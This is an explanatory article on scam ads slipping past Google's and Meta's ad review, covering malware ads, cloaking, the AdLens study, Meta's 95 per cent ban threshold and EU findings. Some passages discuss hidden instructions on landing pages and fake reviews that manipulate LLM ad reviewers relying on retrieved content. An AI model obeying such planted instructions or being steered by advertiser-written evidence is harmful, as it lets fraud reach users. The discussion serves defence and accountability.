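An ad that reached ten million people before its removal counts the same as one that reached nobody, which is another reason to measure what people see. GeoEdge, which monitors ad quality, classed 0.32 per cent of impressions on Google's ad supply as malicious in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 1.09 and 0.61 per cent on two other platforms, according to Novaknown's *Scammers Used Google Ads on at Least 284 Sites* (2026). At Google's rate, somebody who sees 100 Google ads a day would see a malicious one about every three days. GeoEdge can't count the scams it fails to recognise either, but its figure is closer to what a user would want to know. It is compatible with Google's 99 per cent because the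 two measure different things.

Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret. Google blocked or removed 5.1 billion ads in 2024, according to Newsday, and 8.3 billion in 2025. Google may have become better at finding bad ads, scammers may have submitted more of them, or both.

### Fewer suspensions and more verification

Account suspensions fell in 2025 while blocked ads increased. Google suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Google attributes the drop to greater precision, saying that its Gemini models are better at identifying what an ad is for and that it cut incorrect suspensions by 80 per cent.

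Fewer mistaken suspensions are good for honest advertisers, but they can hardly explain the entire drop of 14.3 million suspensions. If an 80 per cent cut in mistakes accounted for all of it, Google must have made about 17.9 million mistaken suspensions in 2024, nearly half of that year's total. Either its enforcement was that inaccurate or something else also reduced suspensions, such as a shift towards blocking individual ads. Google doesn't say how many mistakes it made or how it counts them, and a count based on successful appeals would miss honest advertisers that gave up.

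Google's other main measure against dishonest advertisers is identity verification. Courington recommends that users open the menu on an ad to see who paid for it. She reports that Google has suspended hundreds of thousands of accounts for impersonating public figures since it tightened its impersonation policy in 2024.

A case from November 2026 shows a limit of this approach. The security company Cato Networks found Google ads for the programming tools Claude Code, Codex and Homebrew under the names of real businesses unrelated to software. The ads led to fake installation pages with a command that fetched malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026). Estadão's *Anúncios falsos no Google usam empresas reais para infectar Macs* reports that the attackers used verified profiles. Cato suspects that they had hijacked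 the accounts but can't prove it.

The verification records could still have helped, because the names didn't fit the products. One ad for Codex contained scraps of text about health products. Comparing the new ad with the account's earlier ones would have given a reviewer model good grounds to hold it. The landing page would have been less reliable evidence, because the links sent some visitors to a malicious page and others to harmless content.

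### Meta's search for harmless-looking ads

The LLM that Meta added in October 2026 looks for harmless-seeming ads suspected of "covertly directing people to illegal content or harmful activity", according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights Child Sex Abuse Ads With AI* (2026). *Meta Deploys AI to Catch Facebook Ads Linked to Child Exploitation* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Meta also tests its safety systems for weaknesses and ways to evade them.

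Meta announced the model a month after an investigation by the campaign group Tech Transparency Project. The group's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) identified more than 300 such ads on Facebook and Instagram that year. Most showed an AI-altered photograph of a child, and the vast majority promoted AI apps from China. Meta's advertising partners in China had placed several of the ads. The ads reached more than 29,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026). Meta had removed about half by 1 September and took down the rest after the group alerted it.

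The illegal images were in the ads themselves, so a model for harmless-looking ads would not have been the obvious remedy. Meta's review either missed the images or did not look closely enough before approving the ads, and no hidden instruction, decoy page or fake review is needed to explain why they ran. The October model instead addresses ads whose violations a reviewer can find only by working out where the ads lead. It therefore depends more on landing pages and other fetched material, which makes it more exposed to attacks that exploit trust in retrieved content.

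### Have platforms said anything about hidden instructions?

Google, Meta and OpenAI don't appear to have publicly explained how their ad reviewers handle instructions on a landing page. Google's report for 2025 doesn't mention the subject, although its researchers have searched the wider web for these instructions. Meta's evasion tests could include such instructions, since "evasion" covers hidden text as well as cloaking.

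Google is more open about cloaking. Its *A new way we’re helping others track frauds and scams online* acknowledges that scammers use the technique against Google's moderation systems and staff. It also describes a trend of scammers misusing tracking templates, which let advertisers measure clicks by sending them through another address. Some scammers use the templates to redirect people to pages that falsely claim their computers are infected.

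Platforms have a reasonable motive for saying little about hidden instructions, because details of a defence can help attackers. But they could publish how often attacks succeed without publishing the attacks themselves, as Anthropic already does for browser agents, which face a similar threat. An auditor would learn much more from the number of attempts against ad review and the share that changed a verdict than from a general assurance that the platform uses advanced AI.

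Outside investigators have focused mostly on Google and Meta, so the small number of reported problems at Microsoft, TikTok or Amazon is not evidence that those companies review ads better.

### What AdLens found in Google's own archive

Google built its Ads Transparency Center, a public archive of ads, partly to comply with EU law. Researchers at New York University and Radboud University spent a year developing AdLens, which searches the archive for deceptive software ads. The deception they describe was usually visible in the ad itself, so ad review's failure to catch it had little to do with retrieved content.

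The researchers collected 188,834 ads for software, phone utilities and computer equipment, and had 112,761 left after removing those with identical text. Antipov (2026), in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов*, describes AdLens as working in two stages. In the first, a small model compares each ad with known deceptive ads and ranks it by similarity. In the second, two larger models independently classify the suspicious ads, and a third decides when they disagree. This keeps the cost down because the larger models process only the ads selected in the first stage.

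AdLens found three kinds of deceptive ad:

| Kind of ad | Number found | Impressions in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Scareware, which invents a threat such as a virus | 238 | More than 16 million |
| False promises | 3,346 | About 89.9 million |
| Ads that hide their purpose or advertiser | 258 | 1.6 million for one French ad alone |

One scareware ad claimed that the user's phone had been "severely damaged by 33 types of viruses". The false promises included offers to locate anyone from a phone number or recover photographs deleted years earlier. The most widely seen of these had run for over two years and received 14.5 million impressions, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*. Some ads of the third kind were little more than a button marked "Continue".

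Together, the three groups make up about 3.4 per cent of the ads that AdLens examined. The researchers chose a subject in which they expected deception, so this isn't an estimate for Google as a whole. The figure also depends on how accurate AdLens is, and press accounts of the study give no error rate. If AdLens wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 112,761 ads, nearly 1,130 of the 3,842 it found would be mistakes. Agreement between two models only partly protects against this, since both may make the same mistake. AdLens also misses some deceptive ads. It is weaker on ads with no text, and can't yet read Cyrillic or Arabic lettering inside images.

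The researchers then reported more than 20 suspicious ads from ten groups to Google. They used an EU account because Google tells users the outcome of their reports in the EU but not in the US. Google judged most of the ads compliant. It agreed that some others broke its rules, but these were still visible a week later. An archive may keep showing an ad after it stops running, so their visibility alone is weak evidence that Google didn't act. However, Google replied that it couldn't review one scareware ad that was still gaining impressions.

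Google's 99 per cent figure also leaves out ads that outsiders consider deceptive but that Google reviewed and found compliant with its policies. The disagreement over these ads may be about which ads should be allowed rather than what the system can detect. A better reviewer model that applied the same policy in the same way would clear them again.

Google sometimes removed a reported ad but left related ads running. AdLens traced 42 ads to a single domain connected with TamperedChef, a campaign that spreads data-stealing software through fake PDF programs. The researchers reported one of the ads and Google removed it, but the other 41 kept running. Blocking the domain could have stopped all 42. Ritik Roongta, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that the team had tried to discuss this with Google but received no reply. He also said that blocking domains would require constant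 updates because the advertisers change them often.

The search itself cost the researchers about $115, which covered $96 for a server and less than 12 hours on a graphics processor at $1.57 an hour. Roongta says the system could easily be adapted to the ad libraries of Meta and Amazon. A regulator or small newsroom could therefore afford to check a large platform's approved ads, at least for deception that is visible in the ad.

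### Fake security warnings on 284 websites

AdLens couldn't have found the scam that Netskope, another security company, reported in September 2026, because the ads and their landing pages looked harmless. According to *A Fake Security Locker, Delivered by Google Ads* (Marquez, 2026), the ads led to an ordinary-looking online shop with products and stock photographs. Once the page detected signs of a human visitor, it fetched a full-screen warning, designed for Windows or Mac, that imitated Microsoft or Apple. The warning made the computer seem locked and gave a number to call for help. The people who answered tried to get money, personal details or remote access.

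Earlier examples of cloaking relied on recognising the reviewer's network. This page reacted to the visitor's behaviour, so a crawler on a network the scammers didn't recognise could still have seen only the shop unless it behaved like a person. Saving the page for later inspection wouldn't have helped much either, because the warning existed only in the memory of the visitor's browser, and the shop stayed on the screen if the scammers' server was unavailable.

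According to Novaknown, Netskope traced clicks at 619 of its customer organisations between 31 August and 14 September to more than 250 Google Ads campaign identifiers, on at least 284 legitimate websites. These are minimum figures, because Netskope sees only its own customers' traffic. Netskope blocked the malicious content for the users it observed, so the figures are not counts of victims.

The 284 websites had only given Google space for its ads, and nobody had hacked them. They could influence where the ads led only through the controls Google offers publishers. One website owner described similar fake warnings in August and said he had removed Google's ads from his site. The scams evidently harm publishers as well as users, and Google loses ad space when a publisher leaves.

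Google has restricted ads for third-party technical support since 2018, so the scammers couldn't openly advertise what they were selling. Their shop got around that policy because the prohibited offer appeared only later. Google told Ars Technica that it was investigating the campaigns and would act against accounts that broke its rules. It did not explain why its checks had missed the campaigns, so it isn't known whether its crawler ever retrieved anything but the shop.

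### How certain should a platform be before it bans an advertiser?

Some critics think that platforms let scam ads through because the ads are profitable. The best-known evidence for this comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025. According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser for fraud only if its automated systems calculated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. Meta charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices to deter them. In the documents, Meta also projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

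Meta replied that the documents gave a selective and distorted picture. It called the 10 per cent estimate rough and too inclusive, because it also covered many legitimate ads. It said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months.

A high threshold isn't unreasonable in itself, because a mistaken ban can ruin a small business. The question is how the platform weighs that harm against the harm of fraud. Suppose that *p* is the probability that an advertiser is a fraud, *H* is the harm a fraud does if it stays, and *C* is the harm of banning an honest advertiser. Banning does less harm on average when:

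*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The two sides are equal at *p* = *C* / (*C* + *H*), which is 95 per cent only when *C* is 19 times *H*. A 95 per cent threshold therefore minimises harm only if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one.

This looks hard to defend for an advertiser who empties people's bank accounts, but Meta can reject individual ads or limit an advertiser without a ban, so *H* should include only the harm that remains after these milder measures. A threshold of 95 per cent also protects honest advertisers less than it seems to if, for example, only 80 per cent of the advertisers that a system rates as 95 per cent certain to be frauds actually are.

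If the percentages are accurate, though, many known risks stay on the platform. Of 1,000 advertisers with a 90 per cent chance of being frauds, about 900 are frauds, but the rule bans none of the 1,000 to avoid banning the legitimate ones. Higher prices may drive some away, but those that remain pay the platform more for each ad, which gives it a financial reason to prefer a surcharge to a ban.

The 95 per cent threshold also helps fraudsters who manipulate evidence, because they only have to bring the system's certainty below it, not convince the system that they are honest. Suppose the system puts an advertiser's chance of fraud at 97 per cent, or odds of about 32 to 1. If it then finds a favourable page that it considers twice as likely to exist for an honest seller, the odds halve to about 16 to 1, a 94 per cent chance. A single fake review could therefore prevent a ban even though the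 system still considers the advertiser almost certainly fraudulent. A lower threshold, or a rule that ignores evidence the advertiser could have written, would make this harder.

The documents don't show why Meta chose 95 per cent. It may have wanted a high threshold to protect honest businesses, its own revenue, or both. Meta says in its defence that user reports fell, but they could have fallen because there were fewer scams or because people found reporting difficult or pointless.

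Legal liability could change platforms' incentives by making them pay for some of the harm. In the US, Facebook users who lost money to fake ads sued Meta in 2021 for breaking its own terms of service, which prohibit deceptive ads. One of them, Christopher Calise, says he lost about $49 on a car-engine kit. In July 2026 the users asked a federal appeals court to let the case continue, PPC Land reports. Meta relies on Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them.

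### The European Commission's findings against Meta

European regulators are applying pressure through the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Compliance depends on whether the platform took adequate precautions, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that Meta is responsible for each scam.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that millions of deceptive ads on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024 and used public evidence, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. BEUC, the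 European consumer organisation, also supplied evidence and had asked the Commission to move faster, according to its *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*.

The Commission makes two main criticisms. First, it thinks Meta assessed the risk badly and paid too little attention to tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos or images in which a public figure seems to have profited from an investment. Second, it thinks Meta did too little about the risk, which stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. In particular, it says Meta failed to detect fake accounts created to post scam ads in bulk and didn't give users adequate tools to report the ads. If the reporting tools were inadequate, the fall in user reports is weaker evidence of progress than Meta suggests.

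A preliminary finding doesn't yet oblige Meta to change anything, but the Commission gives examples of what it expects. It wants Meta to establish who is behind its ads, for instance through advertiser verification, and to let users easily report large numbers of suspected scams. It also wants Meta to exchange warnings with banks and other trusted organisations before scams spread, and to use the best available evidence about scammers' tactics when assessing risk. Finally, it expects Meta to detect scams proactively and give human reviewers better training and resources.

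Several of these measures would give a reviewer more evidence from sources advertisers don't control, such as banks' warnings and users' reports. The Commission doesn't mention reviewer models, cloaking or hidden instructions in its announcement, but a duty to study scammers' tactics could cover all three.

The Commission asks for better-equipped human reviewers, while Meta is handing much of their work to LLMs. Meta could do both by giving a smaller staff more training and the hardest cases. It would then need to show that, in the cases its models no longer send to human reviewers, the models catch violations at least as well as people did.

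Meta "firmly" rejects the findings and says it fights scams and the criminals behind them, according to the Associated Press, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators.

If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. That is less than the 10 per cent of revenue linked to scams and banned goods in Meta's documents. The comparison is rough because the 10 per cent figure is global, Meta disputes it, and Meta could recover some of that revenue by selling the space to honest advertisers. Still, it suggests that a fine alone might not be enough, and that the Commission's specific demands on verification and reporting may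 matter more.

The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, has published advice from people who have done this work inside technology companies. In July, Gurley and Allen (2026) of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit for such specialists, compiled the report on fraudulent advertising and account integrity, with contributions from eight experts.
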